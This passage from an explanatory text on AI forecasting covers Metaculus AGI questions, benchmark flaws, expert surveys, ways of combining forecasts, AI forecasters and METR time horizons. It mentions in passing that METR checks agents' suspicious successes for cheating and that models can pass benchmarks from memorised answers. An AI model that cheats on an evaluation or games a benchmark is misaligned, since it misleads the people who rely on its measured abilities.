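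If people disagree over whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date will be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so the panel could rule in 2028 that the event happened in 2027. Metaculus also accepts a confident and credible statement from a developer in place of a demonstration.

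The community's median forecast has moved a long way since early 2020, when it was around 2051, judging by the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The table gives later medians and, where known, the period containing the middle half of the probability.

| Reading | Median date | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat Foundation, July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
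| Metaculus, February 2025 or earlier | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – |

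In the 11 months from the end of August 2025 to late July 2026, the median moved 16 months later, even though AI systems improved greatly. Forecasters may have decided that the remaining abilities were harder than they had thought, or they may have doubted that anyone would run an old Atari game under these exact rules and announce the result. Because the median doesn't distinguish between these explanations, it is a poor guide to when AI will become generally capable.

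Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general AI system". Its criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the criteria in part). The median was April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March, according to copies of the page on Longterm Wiki, and it was October 2032 in July. The two questions have similar names, but their medians are about four years apart. A headline such as "human-like AI by 2026" leaves out this difference, since the forecast behind it concerned only the four tests.

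### How benchmarks fail as targets

A benchmark score is a single public number, but it can still be a poor target for a long-range forecast. RAND warns that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate good systems from better ones. If a forecaster asks today for the highest score on a current benchmark in 2030, the answer is quite likely to be "almost 100%", whether progress is fast or slow.

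Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can score well from memory. Some benchmarks contain faulty items, on which correct answers are marked wrong. A benchmark may also measure something quite different from the work people care about.

SWE-bench Verified had several of these faults. Each of its 500 problems gives a model existing software and a description of a bug, and automated tests check the model's fix. Human reviewers had screened the problems, which is why the name includes "Verified". On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of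 coding ability. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models had failed and where one would expect to find most of the bad tests. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still enough to make a forecast about high scores unreliable. If the target was 95%, a model might miss it despite writing sound fixes for every problem, and another could reach it by remembering the accepted fixes.

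Even a flawless coding benchmark would cover only part of a programmer's job. Programmers also decide what to build, ask colleagues what they meant and maintain the result for years. A forecaster who wants to use benchmark scores to predict programming jobs needs evidence that higher scores go together with less demand for programmers.

The same model can score very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depending on the test set-up. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. On 3 September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another.

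The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher one came from a harness with OpenAI's features for managing the information available to a model during a long task. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models, while OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

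A forecast of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have come true under one set-up but not yet under the other, so the forecaster has to specify in advance which score counts. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher score is closer to what a customer might achieve with OpenAI's own tools.

Resolution criteria for a benchmark should name its version, the harness, the organisation that runs the test and any limit on cost. They should also say what happens if the organisers correct the questions or withdraw the benchmark. RAND recommends benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that software generates afresh for each run, and secret questions under strict access controls. Fresh questions make memorisation harder, but they may be easier or more difficult than the old ones, so organisers have to check that a score of 80% still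 reflects the same level of ability a year later.

### Splitting a broad claim

A forecaster can break a claim such as "AI will take over customer-service work by 2029" into smaller questions that cover the three stages, because no single number is enough to settle it.

| Question | What a yes would leave open |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will an AI system resolve at least as many of 1,000 secret test calls as experienced staff, according to judges who don't know which is which? | Whether it can handle live callers who are angry or dishonest |
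| By the end of 2027, will a company sell such a system for less than $1 per resolved call? | Whether other companies will trust it |
| In 2028, will at least five of the ten largest US banks report that AI resolves over half of their calls without a person? | Whether customers got what they needed |
| At those banks in 2028, will customers served by AI call back within a week no more often than customers served by staff? | Whether dissatisfied customers simply gave up |
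| Will the US government's count of customer service representatives for May 2029 be at least 25% below its count for May 2025? | Whether AI caused the fall |

Suppose the forecaster gives the first question a 70% chance. If the answer is yes, she gives a 50% chance that the banks will adopt the technology, and if they do, a 40% chance that employment will fall by a quarter. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14%. Employment could also fall that much for other reasons. If she gives that a 10% chance in the 65% of cases where the banks don't adopt the technology, it adds 6.5 percentage points. She then forecasts about a 20% chance that employment will fall by a quarter.

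The smaller questions help when people disagree. A colleague who puts the fall in employment at 5% may share her view of the technology but think banks will be slow to use it. The answers about test calls will arrive more than a year before the employment figures, so both can start correcting their views early.

Splitting the claim also has drawbacks. The questions about banks can't resolve unless the banks publish comparable figures, so the forecaster may have to arrange a survey first. She can also overlook a way the outcome could happen. If small firms replace their staff while large banks hesitate, her 10% for other causes will be too low.

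The set still doesn't cover lower wages or worse working conditions for the remaining staff, jobs that appear under a new title, or a rare but expensive failure such as an AI system that gives criminals access to thousands of accounts. A ministry concerned with any of these would need to add questions about them.

### The objection from uneven capability

Some critics think the search for a better definition of AGI is misguided because AI systems are good and bad at different things from people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that even people who accept "AI that can match humans at most tasks" can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. If AI is far better than any person at some tasks and worse than a child at others, there may never be a recognisable moment when it reaches human level. A definition that requires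 AI to match humans at every task would not be met until AI mastered its worst one, and by then it may already have transformed the economy.

Dafoe says AGI is a useful concept only if the relevant abilities arrive together, probably because they all depend on general reasoning. They would also have to transform society and arrive before most other transformative capabilities. In 2018 he thought AI might become superhuman at surveillance, hacking or even inventing before it was generally intelligent.

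The history of the Metaculus question gives some support to the critics. If Mollick is right, GPT-3 passed the Winograd test in 2020, GPT-4 passed the SAT test in 2023 and GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but no AI system had passed the Atari test by early 2026. The question's author chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, yet AI systems passed three of them years apart. However, four tests are a small sample, and the Atari test may have gone unpassed partly because few developers tried it.

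Forecasters can still predict particular capabilities when AI's abilities are uneven. AI developers already base some of their safety rules on what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, whether or not the same model can play an Atari game. For the economy, forecasters can follow Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee and estimate when AI will be able to do each of several shares of human work, instead of giving a date for only one share.

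A single threshold may still matter if crossing it changes the pace of other advances. The main candidate is the automation of AI research, because systems that did nearly all of it could speed up their own improvement and close many of the remaining gaps in capability. But AI research consists of many tasks, from writing code to choosing which experiments are worth running, and AI may automate these unevenly too. Forecasters would therefore learn more by asking about each task than by treating the automation of AI research as a single event.

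## Whose judgement to use and how to combine it

After turning a claim about AI into checkable questions, a forecaster has to decide who should answer them. People can know a subject very well and still predict it badly, so AI researchers, the obvious people to ask, may not forecast AI well.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts performed well. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Those who performed well usually had repetitive tasks, predictable outcomes and good feedback.

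The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer reliable clues and they get enough practice to learn them. Klein had come to the question by studying fire commanders with good instincts, and Kahneman by studying the mistakes people make when they trust their instincts. An experienced nurse can sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because infections produce early signs and she has seen many sick babies. A trader can't sense which share will rise, because any publicly known clue would already have changed the price. People without skilled intuition can feel just as sure as people who have it, so confidence doesn't help to tell them apart.

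AI forecasters work under good conditions for some questions and terrible ones for others.

| Condition | Forecasting a benchmark score six months ahead | Forecasting the year AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Partly: scores often follow a trend until a new method breaks it | Hardly: there are no past cases |
| Rapid feedback | Yes, within months | No, perhaps not for decades |
| Repeated practice | Yes: developers release many models each year | No: it can happen only once |

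Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked predictions of human-level AI against a longer list of such conditions. (Stuart Armstrong is not the J. Scott Armstrong who edited the forecasting handbook.) They found that only one condition, that everyone expects some errors, clearly favoured the forecasters. They also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning money and hard work, from progress by "insight", meaning new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long a large project will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who derives a date for AGI from the growth of computing power therefore assumes that AGI needs no new ideas, and should defend that assumption.

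Long-range political forecasting has similar problems. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible, which goes further than the evidence, because a better method could exist even if specialists can't beat newspaper readers. Barbara Mellers and colleagues later found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is far shorter than the decades that many AGI forecasts cover.

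One person can be an expert in some parts of a job and not in others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. An AI researcher often learns within days whether a change to a model's training has worked, so her judgement about the next experiment deserves some trust, but she rarely gets feedback on her predictions about employment in 2040. A superforecaster has had feedback on many questions with set dates, mostly about politics and economics, but may not know what limits current AI systems.

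Organisers can combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill by asking AI researchers what would speed up or slow down progress and experienced forecasters to turn the answers into probabilities. They can't assume that either group is more accurate, since superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well on 38 near-term questions that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored.

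### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala also analysed a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. If the predictor had described something slightly more or less capable than human-level AI, Armstrong used the date unchanged.

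Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and the dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they call "expert", 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was published, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They found no sign that experts knew more than anyone else about when AI would arrive. They also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

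The comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how people reached their predictions, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

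Armstrong then compared the predictions by the predictor's actual field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though each contains few predictions. The table doesn't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may give early dates because they understand the problem better, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that career.

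Correcting the column leaves other weaknesses in the data. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction, so early dates are probably overrepresented. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years, so the failed predictions were bound to be short-range. The disagreement among experts is more informative. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one is badly wrong, and someone outside the field has no good way to tell which.

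### The AI Impacts surveys

Survey researchers can choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to publish, and the choice matters a lot. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the AGI groups also gave the earliest dates.

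AI Impacts, Grace's research group, tried to avoid this by inviting everyone who had published at leading AI conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people the researchers reached.

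A large sample doesn't make up for a low response rate. Suppose the 15% who reply give an average probability of 40% for some event, and the 85% who don't reply would have given 20%. The true average for the field is then 23%, but the survey would report 40% however many people it included.

Some respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the probability that the event would happen within set numbers of years. The first group's answers tended to imply earlier dates, although both groups were describing the same kind of belief. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

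Changing the event being forecast had a much larger effect. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, defines HLMI as machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

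| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Slow adoption by businesses can't explain the gap, because both questions are about when automation will be feasible, not when it will happen.

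The respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, since the word "occupation" suggests employers, customers and laws. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before forecasting full automation, respondents forecast when particular occupations would be automated, including one they expected to be among the last, so they would have had a difficult case in mind. People who read only "every task" may have pictured tasks computers already do well. Different people answered the two questions, so few of them could have noticed the conflict.

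A single survey can support two different dates for when AI researchers expect machines to outperform people, 2047 and 2116. Anyone using these surveys should quote both dates and treat the gap as a sign of how unstable the answers are.

The 50% date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Such a large shift may reflect only a modest change in belief. If the average probability rises by half a percentage point a year around the 50% mark, adding 10 points to everyone's forecast moves the 50% date 20 years earlier. The 10% date for HLMI, which was much sooner, moved only from 2029 to 2027.

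Survey results can change partly because different people answer. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2022) partly avoided this in a 2019 survey by questioning some of the researchers from 2016 again. The date by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI questions the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and will run for three years, with new questions each month. The panel has over 300 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. FRI compares their answers with those of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the public participants had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged. FRI weights their answers to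 match the US population, but this can't correct for their greater interest in forecasting.

Asking the same people a question twice can show that they changed their minds, which two separate samples cannot. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

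The comparison groups also disagree in ways that a survey of experts alone can miss. FRI asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave an even chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than the experts, although people often assume superforecasters are more cautious.

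Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel also forecast AGI. FRI defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

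The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Together, these figures imply a 40% probability of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
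| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is about 40%.

These results are approximate because FRI published the median answer to each question separately. Suppose three experts give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 80%, 50% and 95%, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two probabilities gives 16%, 25% and 86%, which have a median of 25%. Someone with access to each person's answers should multiply first and then take the median.

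Inconsistent wording also causes some trouble. A footnote in the FRI article describes the event as a system outperforming the top human on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. A system that beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation but lost to the best people would meet the first definition but not the footnote's.

A majority vote by the panel gives the question a clear resolution, but it makes panellists forecast each other's opinions as well as AI. The majority might recognise AGI years after some members do. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a related problem with another LEAP question, which asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Her answer of 25% is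 a forecast of a vote, so it would be wrong to report it as a 25% chance of rapid progress. One argument for such questions is that people may answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

The medians also don't show how unsure the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each account for about half of the variation in LEAP's answers. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 100, and so is the variance between their centres. If both experts came to agree on 2050 but remained as unsure as before, half of the total variance would remain.

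### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares the forecasts of five groups and finds none of them especially reliable. Many users will therefore want to combine several forecasts, and the rule they choose can change the answer a lot.

Suppose three people give a dangerous AI capability probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 61/3, or about 20%. The median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. First convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiply them and take the cube root, because there are three forecasts:

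(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104

Then convert the result back into a probability: 0.104/(1 + 0.104), or about 9.4%.

In the earlier example, a company should buy protection against a cyberattack if the probability of an attack is above 10%. If these three forecasts were about that attack, the company would buy protection if it used the mean, decline it if it used the geometric mean of odds, and be indifferent if it used the median.

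The rules also react differently when one person changes her forecast.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The mean is right if one of the three people has the correct model of the situation and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the average of their probabilities is the probability of the event. A safety team may also like the mean because it is always at least a third of the highest of the three forecasts, so two sceptics can't cancel out one well-informed warning. The disadvantage is that a careless alarmist has as much influence as a well-informed expert.

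The median suits a large group in which some members may have misread the question, typed the wrong number or exaggerated to influence the result. In the table, it stays at 10% throughout. This protects it from bad forecasts, but it also means that if the person at 50% sees strong new evidence and moves to 90%, the median does not change. The median also works for AGI dates when some people answer "never". If three people say 2035, 2050 and never, the median is 2050, and the mean does not exist.

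The geometric mean of odds is easiest to defend when the forecasters are competent and their extreme probabilities reflect real evidence. Under this method, a move from 1% to 0.01% is a large change because the odds fall by a factor of about 100, but it barely changes the arithmetic mean. This sensitivity is reasonable if the forecaster can distinguish the two probabilities, but few people can do that for an unprecedented event. A single forecast of 0% would also make the combined probability zero. Anyone who uses the geometric mean of odds for AI risks should therefore set a lower limit on individual forecasts before seeing them.

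### When forecasters share their sources

All three rules produce a number between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the best answer is outside that range. Suppose the base rate of an event is 10%, and each of two forecasters has a separate piece of evidence that raises her probability to 30%. The odds start at 1/9 and rise to 3/7, so each piece of evidence multiplies them by about 3.86. If the pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knows both should multiply the odds by 3.86 twice. This gives odds of about 1.65, or a probability of 62%.

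If both forecasters got their evidence from the same report, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is still 30%. The organiser can't tell which case applies from the forecasts alone, and so has to ask what each person relied on.

Shared sources also limit what a larger group can achieve. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n forecasters is then:

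σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts has an error variance of 0.505σ². The average of two forecasts with independent errors does slightly better, at 0.5σ². People who forecast AI often read the same benchmark results, company announcements and well-known forecasts, so a large group of them may contain much less information than its size suggests.

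An organiser can reduce the problem by averaging forecasts that rely on the same source before combining them with others. Suppose four people rely on one trend chart and give 60%, while a fifth studies how companies adopt software and gives 10%. The simple mean is 50%, but averaging the four first and then weighting the two sources equally gives 35%. Equal weighting is better only if the two sources are about equally good, which the organiser has to judge. The organiser can also stop people from copying each other's first answers by collecting them separately, as in the Delphi procedure.

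### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now contribute forecasts to the group. Those built for forecasting search the news, collect data and give a probability with reasons. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times. An organiser could therefore ask an AI system hundreds of small questions about AI progress that would be too expensive to put to a human team.

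AI systems' accuracy on short-range questions has improved quickly. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) still put AI behind its professional forecasters and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Its spring tournament, which began in January, compared a team of the best AI systems with ten professionals on 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems to prevent copying. A score of zero meant equal accuracy, and a negative score meant the professionals did better. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 for an AI team in the second quarter of 2025.

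The result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, because the interval also allows for a small but real human lead. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, though many of the AI team's wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

The tournament also provides some evidence on how to combine forecasts. Metaculus formed teams of different sizes from the AI systems, adding the best performers first, and took each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. The best system alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because the added members were less accurate. The differences among the small teams could be due to chance, but the decline in larger teams suggests that an organiser should choose members by their record before adding more.

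On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to anyone. A developer in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

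Rankings in open competitions can also mislead, because many entrants answer few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a Metaculus system built on a general-purpose model ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd, but in the bottom half, when compared only with the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

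The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a separate test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so FRI has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The comparison is also biased against AI because it sets a single model against the median of a group of people, as a comment on FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* notes.

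Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 entrants and found none that reliably beat that price. The test has to be strict because about 26 of 527 entrants would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck even if none could really beat the price. An entrant can score well on these questions by staying close to the price, so averaging its forecast with the market's may count the same information twice.

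According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have improved since, but the specialists interviewed for the article still thought them worse than top superforecasters at such questions. A ministry can have some confidence in an AI system's forecast of next quarter's customer-service employment, but it should be more careful with the system's estimate of how a new licensing rule would change employment.

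Developers can have AI systems practise forecasting in a way that people can't. They can give a system only the information available before some past date, ask for a forecast, compare it with what happened and repeat the exercise with different instructions. This helps only if the system hasn't already learned the outcome from its training data, which is hard to rule out. It also can't help predict the year AGI arrives, and a system that learned about that subject from published forecasts may largely repeat them.

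## Extrapolating trends and modelling AI progress

Superforecasters, AI researchers and AI systems often start from the same few trends when they forecast AI. Most of these trends are exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor over any period of a given length. If the quantity starts at S and doubles every D months, its value after t months is S × 2^(t/D), and it reaches a target T after log₂(T/S) doublings.

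A small error in the doubling time becomes a large error in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster assumes that something doubles every four months when it really doubles every five. Over five years, she will predict 15 doublings instead of 12, so her forecast will be eight times too high.

### How forecast error grows

The most famous exponential trend in technology is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well similar trends predict the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They described each cost as a random walk with drift:

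y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. Drawing a line through all the past data would instead assume that the cost returns to the line after a shock. In a random walk, shocks never fade, so they accumulate.

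If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, and K is the estimated size of a typical shock, the expected squared error is:

E[(error/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes and less when the record is longer. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K as well. The table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

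| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 20 yearly changes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

For transistors, the drift was −0.50 a year and K was 0.24. A forecaster with 20 yearly changes would predict that the cost falls to 1/148 of its current level in ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.7 in either direction. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of 6.4.

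Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For each past date, they made forecasts from the five latest changes and compared them with what happened. The formula worked well across thousands of these forecasts. However, shocks tended to be followed by shocks in the same direction, which makes the errors somewhat larger than the simple version implies, so they added a correction. They also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because those hadn't clearly improved. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. The formula therefore applies to technologies that are already improving, and doesn't guard against choosing one that isn't.

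Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted the size of the shocks as K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement). One popular measure of AI ability has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, which would put its K at about 1.0. With six yearly changes on record, a two-year forecast would typically be wrong by three doublings, or 20 months of progress. This is a rough guess because it extends the fitted line beyond the sample, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. The AI measure has also followed its trend more smoothly than the guess implies.

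Forecasters sometimes extrapolate trends over a measure of effort instead of time, hoping to improve accuracy. Wright's law, for example, ties falling costs to cumulative production. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when time-based forecasts from Moore's law are too high, those from Wright's law usually are too, by a similar amount. Forecasters who extrapolate an AI trend over both time and computing power therefore shouldn't treat the two results as independent confirmation of each other.

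### METR's time horizons

The AI measure in that example is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One reason to measure length, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that AI agents often seem to fail because they can't string many steps together, even when they have the skill for each step.

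METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

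P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is 1/2), and b sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of 80 minutes. METR then plots models' horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

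METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers know as little about the background as a new hire would. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any five hours of office work. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success on a single task can be far from it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

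In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A working month of about 167 hours (10,020 minutes) is about 31 times as long, so reaching it would take about five doublings. The projected date for reaching it depends on which part of the record we use to estimate the doubling time.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
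|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 |

The starting value matters less than the choice of starting year. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which would put the earliest date between October 2026 and April 2027. The choice of starting year moves that date by 17 months, and no statistical test can settle which year to use. The choice depends on whether the forecaster thinks that whatever sped up progress around 2024 will last.

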